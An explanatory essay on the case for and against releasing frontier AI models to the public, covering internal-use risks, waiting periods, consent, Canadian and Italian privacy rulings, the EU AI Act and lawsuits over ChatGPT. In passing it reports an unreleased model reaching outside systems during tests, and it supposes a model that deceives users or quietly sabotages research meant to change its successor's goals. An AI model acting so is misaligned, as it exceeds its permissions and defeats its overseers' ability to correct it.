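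METR had made a related point in January 2025, arguing that an AI model can do harm before it is released. Testing a car before sale makes sense because a car is mainly a danger to people once somebody drives it. With an AI model, thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and it may pursue unwanted goals during training or internal use. Theft is especially hard to deal with afterwards because a stolen copy stays dangerous even if the developer stops using the original.

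AI models can pose risks even before they are released. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, and the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning had warned that companies often had not put safeguards on the models they used internally. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

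But METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, better security and monitoring inside companies, and disclosure of how companies manage the risks. It did not conclude that they should release models sooner. These measures address the same dangers that earlier release would, without making the model public. However, they can't give people outside the company direct experience of the model, and they work only if the company or an inspector carries them out properly.

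### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. One idea was a waiting period before a company could use a newly trained model internally to help develop a more capable one. The period might last 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later.

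Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment. Anthropic had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment.

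Two days after Amodei's essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that would give the public the model during the waiting period. Under his proposal, a company could not use a model to build its successor until people outside the company had been using it for at least 90 days. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* had made a similar proposal the week before.

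Patel's main argument is that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, it shouldn't trust the model to build the next one. The successor could do everything the current model can, and more. Patel also said the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before using the model to build its successor.

Patel's argument isn't quite right about misuse, because a public model has to withstand strangers who want help with a bioweapon, whereas a company can choose which employees use an internal one. A model that always follows its user's instructions could be acceptable in a well-supervised research team and dangerous on a public website. The argument works much better for models that might deceive their users, because employees and the public both need protection from those.

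The 90-day waiting period also may not show whether a model is safe to use for frontier AI research. Patel allows that the public version might refuse to do this research, so that rivals could not use it to get ahead. The public would then never see how the model behaves on the task that the waiting period is meant to make safer. A model might help people honestly with their tax returns and still sabotage an experiment that would change its successor's goals. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, liked the proposal but was not convinced that an uneventful release would be strong evidence that a model was safe for this research.

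The amendment could still be useful even if it doesn't prove that. It would stop a company from getting the research benefits of a model while keeping it hidden, and would give outside researchers three months to study the model. Other AI Futures forecasters think even Amodei's plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called it a step in the right direction but wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement with China.

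### Misuse

The most obvious objection to earlier release is that some users would do serious harm. According to Mills, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their best internal models, and people at both have discussed not releasing future ones.

The AI Futures author accepted that delaying the release of the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. The effect over one to five years was less clear, because release also gives more defenders access and shows society what to prepare for. A long delay followed by a large jump in public capabilities could leave people less prepared than a series of smaller jumps.

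The balance also varies with the kind of harm. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and repair flaws in software, so it makes sense to give trusted organisations a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against, but a developer can block many dangerous biology requests with less disruption to defenders' work. In both cases, the sensible response is to restrict particular uses or users for a time, which still allows the developer to release the rest of the model.

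### Rivals

A released model also helps competitors, who can use it in their own research or train their models on its answers, which is called distillation. The AI Futures author considered the resulting faster progress plausibly the biggest drawback of release, though probably smaller than the benefits. Faster progress would leave less time for safety work and shrink the leading company's lead, which it might otherwise have used to be more careful.

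Blocking AI research on the public version, as Anthropic has begun trying to do, reduces the problem but creates another. The programmer and researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, objected that Anthropic was reserving this use for itself. He suggested that, to slow recursive self-improvement, the company with the top model should let everyone else use it for frontier research but not do so itself. He said this would by definition keep the frontier from advancing.

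Howard's rule would not stop a race, at least not for long. A rival could use the top model to build a better one, which would move the frontier. That rival would then have to stop, and the next company could take its turn. The rule would spread power more evenly, and it might slow progress by keeping each leader from building directly on its own success.

### The falling incentive to release

OpenAI's argument depends on developers wanting to release their models. That was reasonable to assume in 2022, because a public chatbot brought attention, users and soon revenue. Patel expects this incentive to weaken as AI gets better at AI research.

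Preparing a public release takes work that does little for research. A company has to build filters, satisfy its lawyers, make the model run securely on partners' computers, and train it for tasks such as designing slides. Public anger over lost jobs could also make releases unpopular. The company that first builds AI far beyond human ability might earn much more than it could by selling current models for a few extra months.

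There are signs of this already. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming agent Codex, as saying that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Astra had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. An investor letter that Patel cited estimated that Anthropic accounted for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) reports that METR found that the rate of progress in AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. METR published the finding shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and left out data that Anthropic would not let it share.

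Developers still have financial reasons to release their models. Training and running models is very expensive, and customers supply much of the money. A company that kept its best model to itself would also have to persuade investors to pay for something they couldn't see people using. But it could keep customers happy for some time with a weaker model, especially if its rivals did the same.

If Patel is right, the commercial pressure that once led developers to release chatbots quickly will start leading them to withhold their best models. A developer that keeps releasing its best models, even though it loses a meaningful part of its lead by doing so, will then be giving much better evidence than OpenAI could in 2022 that it believes release makes AI safer.

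## Users as test subjects

When a developer releases a chatbot to learn what it does, its users are taking part in an experiment. Meta AI came close to telling users this when it called its demo part of the research, and OpenAI's label for ChatGPT, "research preview", implies something similar. Doctors who experiment on people owe them certain protections, and since at least the 1980s writers on engineering ethics have asked what engineers owe the first people to live with a new technology.

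In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people can't yet judge its benefits and risks from experience, regardless of how its developer labels it. A technology can be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. Van de Poel gives the example of nuclear power. Engineers have run nuclear plants for over fifty years, but nobody has stored the waste for anything like the 10,000 years it may require. Similarly, people now know that ChatGPT invents references, but they don't yet know how confiding in it for ten years affects someone.

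Some philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right word. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of articles on the subject, summarises an argument by one contributor, Kroes, that scientific control loses its usual meaning once a technology is out in society. This is a fair point about a launch, which has no comparison group. But an A/B test does have one, so OpenAI was running an experiment in the ordinary scientific sense when it tried out the flattering version of GPT-4o on some of its users.

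### Van de Poel's conditions

Van de Poel went through three codes for research on people and matched their rules to four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be fair. He then adapted the rules into sixteen conditions for technology.

Van de Poel thought individual informed consent was poorly suited to technology, for three reasons. It may be impossible to find everyone whom a technology will affect. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. And nobody can fully inform people about risks that are still unknown. He replaced individual consent with four conditions: the subjects know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body approves it, the subjects can influence it, and they can withdraw.

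The first two reasons are weak for a chatbot's users, because the developer can ask each of them to agree before their first message, and anyone who refuses loses only their own access. The reasons are much stronger for people who never use the chatbot but are affected by it.

Here is a rough assessment of two launches of 2022 against the main conditions.

| Condition | BlenderBot 3 | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
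| Other reasonable ways of learning come first | Partly: tests with paid workers, no small public trial | Partly: tests with trainers, friends and family, no small public trial |
| Monitoring that respects privacy | Mostly: a choice about sharing, and removal of identifying details before publication | Partly: trainers might read chats, with no way to refuse on the opening screens |
| Ability and willingness to stop or adapt | Partly: Meta could close the page but not recall the downloadable models | Mostly: OpenAI could change the model or close the page |
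| Deliberate scaling up | Partly: adults in the United States only | No: a million users in five days |
| Reasonable hope of social benefit | Yes | Yes |
| Informed subjects | Mostly | Partly |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | No | No |
| Subjects' influence over the experiment | Barely: feedback on replies | Barely: feedback and a contest |
| Freedom to withdraw | Partly: users could leave, but not take back what they had shared | Partly: the same |
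| Protection of vulnerable people | Partly: visitors had to confirm that they were over 18 | Barely: no age verification |
| Reversal of harm, or compensation | No arrangement | No arrangement |

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, so a release that fails one needs a justification but isn't necessarily wrong. Democratic approval is the easiest condition to argue about, because governments approve new drugs before sale but not new websites, and a chatbot resembles both in some ways.

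The scale of OpenAI's release is harder to excuse, because the company could have admitted people gradually, as Google did with LaMDA, and still received plenty of feedback. OpenAI hurried because it feared being overtaken by a rival, but hurrying benefited the company rather than the people it was testing the chatbot on.

### Why the rules for medical research seldom apply

Van de Poel compared three codes: the Nuremberg Code, written after Nazi experiments on prisoners; the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's own statement; and the Common Rule, a set of US regulations. All three require informed consent. The Declaration also calls for review by an ethics committee and for treatment and compensation for anyone injured by the research.

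The Common Rule and the Declaration of Helsinki usually don't apply to a company that releases a chatbot. The Common Rule covers research that US federal agencies carry out or fund, and the Declaration concerns medical research. The Common Rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a company that studies users only to improve its own product could argue that it isn't doing research. Meta would have struggled to argue this about BlenderBot 3, since it published its data and findings for other scientists, but the Common Rule still didn't apply because Meta funded the work itself.

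In 2012, Facebook altered what nearly 690,000 people saw in their news feeds to find out whether moods spread between users. After an outcry, the journal that published the results noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy that protects people who take part in research.

A university psychologist with a federal grant may need a committee's approval to ask fifty students about their mood, while a company needs nobody's permission to change the personality of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people talk to.

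### Consent in practice

BlenderBot 3's users had more say than most, because they could untick a box to keep a conversation from researchers. But the box was ticked by default, so Meta counted people who never noticed it as willing.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT's first users only a notice that trainers might review their conversations. In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators found that this kind of notice was not enough. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) presents their findings, which cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began.

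The regulators accepted that training on users' conversations improved the chatbot and that the benefits were in proportion to the remaining risk to privacy, but they objected to how OpenAI obtained permission. OpenAI argued that people had implied their consent by using the service. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators replied that OpenAI needed express consent, because the conversations could contain sensitive details and many users had little idea that a company might train a model on their conversations or have a person read them.

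Quebec's regulator, which applies a different law, found that account holders were adequately informed but people using the free web version were not. It also held that training on users' chats should have been off by default.

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but agreed to several changes. Within three months of the report, it would start telling logged-out ChatGPT users, before their first message, that it may review their chats and train on them. The federal regulator considered the complaint conditionally resolved, partly because the public now understands the practice better, but Quebec's regulator considered the consent problem unresolved.

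AI companies now normally train on chats from personal accounts by default. OpenAI may train on the chats of individual users, including paying subscribers, unless they switch the setting off. Anthropic used to leave most consumers' chats out of training, but in 2025 it asked them to accept new terms with the training setting already switched on. Google has a similar arrangement for its chatbot Gemini, tied to the setting that saves a user's activity. Companies generally exempt business customers, who have lawyers and would switch to a competitor.

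When a setting is on by default, people who know about it and object can turn it off. The developer learns little about what everyone else wants, because someone who agrees and someone who has never opened the settings both leave it on.

### People who never agreed

A user who asks a chatbot how to answer a friend's message may paste in the friend's name, illness and marital troubles. The user has accepted the terms, but the friend hasn't and will probably never know the details were shared. Removing identifying details before publication, as Meta did, reduces the danger to such people, but they still have no choice about whether their information is used.

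Far more people are in the training data because they wrote something online, or because somebody wrote about them. The Canadian regulators reported that over 99% of the pre-training data came from publicly accessible sources, including social media and discussion forums. OpenAI told them that it can't yet make a trained model unlearn a particular fact. It can block a person's details from appearing in replies and filter them out of later training, but only after verifying that the details belong to the person asking, which is difficult if that person has a common name. The regulators of Alberta and British Columbia concluded that OpenAI had not obtained the consent their laws require for this data, and could not obtain it.

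A user's actions can also harm other people. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had been confiding in ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI, claiming that the chatbot contributed to her death. Whatever the courts decide, Adams could not have agreed to the risk through a notice shown to her son. Van de Poel's collective conditions make most sense for bystanders like Adams, since only a public body could have weighed the risk on their behalf.

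### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator to interrupt the public testing of ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI closed the service in Italy. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April on condition that OpenAI made several changes, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. Around the same time, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their chats out of training.

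In December 2024, after further investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and did not inform people properly, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. It also objected to the lack of age verification and ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

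On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds, unrelated to how OpenAI had treated its users. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company with a main office in the EU answers chiefly to the regulator of the country where that office is. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. The company set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the fault of March 2023, and Ireland's regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's main European establishment in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the case at that point, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

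The judge examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so whether ChatGPT's training broke European privacy law is still undecided. Ireland is now mainly responsible for pursuing that question. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the annulled decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe.

In its court filings, OpenAI called the launch a "research preview" meant to gather feedback. The Garante had given that label little weight, and its findings covered the period from ChatGPT's first day.

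### What a research label changes in European law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A public chatbot will rarely qualify, because people also use it for other purposes, such as writing job applications and asking about medical symptoms.

A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but the Act excludes testing in real-world conditions. It also defines supply to the market as providing a system for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that opened a free research preview to Europeans today would therefore probably be placing it on the market. A university that put a chatbot online purely for a study would have a better argument that its activity wasn't commercial.

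The Act provides a formal way to test certain high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, on the public before sale. The developer submits a plan to the authorities for approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. Participants must normally give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and must protect vulnerable participants.

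These rules closely resemble van de Poel's conditions, but a general chatbot normally isn't on the high-risk list, so its developer can release it without following them. The developer must still tell people that they are talking to a machine, document the underlying model and, if the model is among the most powerful, assess and reduce its larger risks. Whether or not the products are labelled "research", a recruitment firm that tries out new software on 200 applicants may need their informed consent, while the developer of a chatbot with millions of users doesn't need it under the Act.

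### Lawsuits over rushed releases

In the United States, people who blame a hasty release for an injury mostly have to sue. The best-known case began on 26 August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which holds a company responsible for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. They allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing of GPT-4o to one week to launch before a rival model from Google. They also allege that OpenAI automatically blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

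On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In its formal answer that November, it denied causing Raine's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safety measures, which OpenAI's terms forbade, and that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than a hundred times.

In February 2026 the court put twelve such cases under common management. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case and the one about Suzanne Adams among them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) noted that of the eight cases covered by the lawyers' request, five concerned deaths and two concerned minors. They were still pending in October, when lawyers filed four more that they expected to join the group.

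Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the judge to halt or dismiss the case because it overlapped with the state case about his mother. The judge refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

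OpenAI could end the strict liability claims early by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, because strict liability applies only to products. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reported that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". In a similar case against Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint was about its design. Negligence claims don't depend on whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

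The families will also have to show that rushing the testing made a difference. More weeks of the same tests might have changed nothing, since OpenAI did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until October 2025. Longer testing of GPT-4o would have helped only if it had included long conversations with people in distress. The families' stronger argument may be that OpenAI should have thought of such tests, whatever the launch date.

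These suits can't settle how much a research label protects a developer, because OpenAI released GPT-4o as an ordinary part of its service. But the label might help a developer more in an American court than under the AI Act. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A customer who has just read that a chatbot is an unfinished experiment might reasonably expect it to be less safe.

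Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety it could not deliver, and also of moving from one release to the next without enough testing. Iowa's separate claim, over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, comes closest to treating the experiment itself as the wrong.

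### A free tool with a warning

Developers can fairly object that using a chatbot differs from joining a drug trial. A volunteer in an early trial may get no benefit from the drug, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT gets free help with a letter within seconds. If the chatbot does badly, the usual result is a poor letter. Sending every update to an ethics committee would also delay repairs. After an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI restored the older version in about a day, and a month of review beforehand would have helped no one.

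This is a good answer for most conversations, but it relies heavily on the warning. The Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT's notice about errors was not prominent and that OpenAI did not consistently tell users to check facts. GPT-3.5 gave no sources to check them against. Even a prominent warning only helps people who can act on it. A student can look up a reference, but someone whom a chatbot has encouraged in a delusion will probably struggle to remember that it makes mistakes, and a warning does not help that person's family.

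The benefits and the worst harms also fall on different people. Hundreds of millions of better letters don't make up for a family's loss of a relative, which is why van de Poel asks for compensation as well as a fair distribution of risks. At present, the family has to spend years in court trying to prove what caused the death.

Developers could meet much of the criticism about consent, and still do their research, by training only on chats that users agree to share. If 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users agreed, OpenAI would have conversations from eight million people. Volunteers might differ from other users, and those in trouble might be the least likely to sign up. Developers would therefore still have a reason to check a sample of everyone's chats for safety failures, which they could do without training on them.
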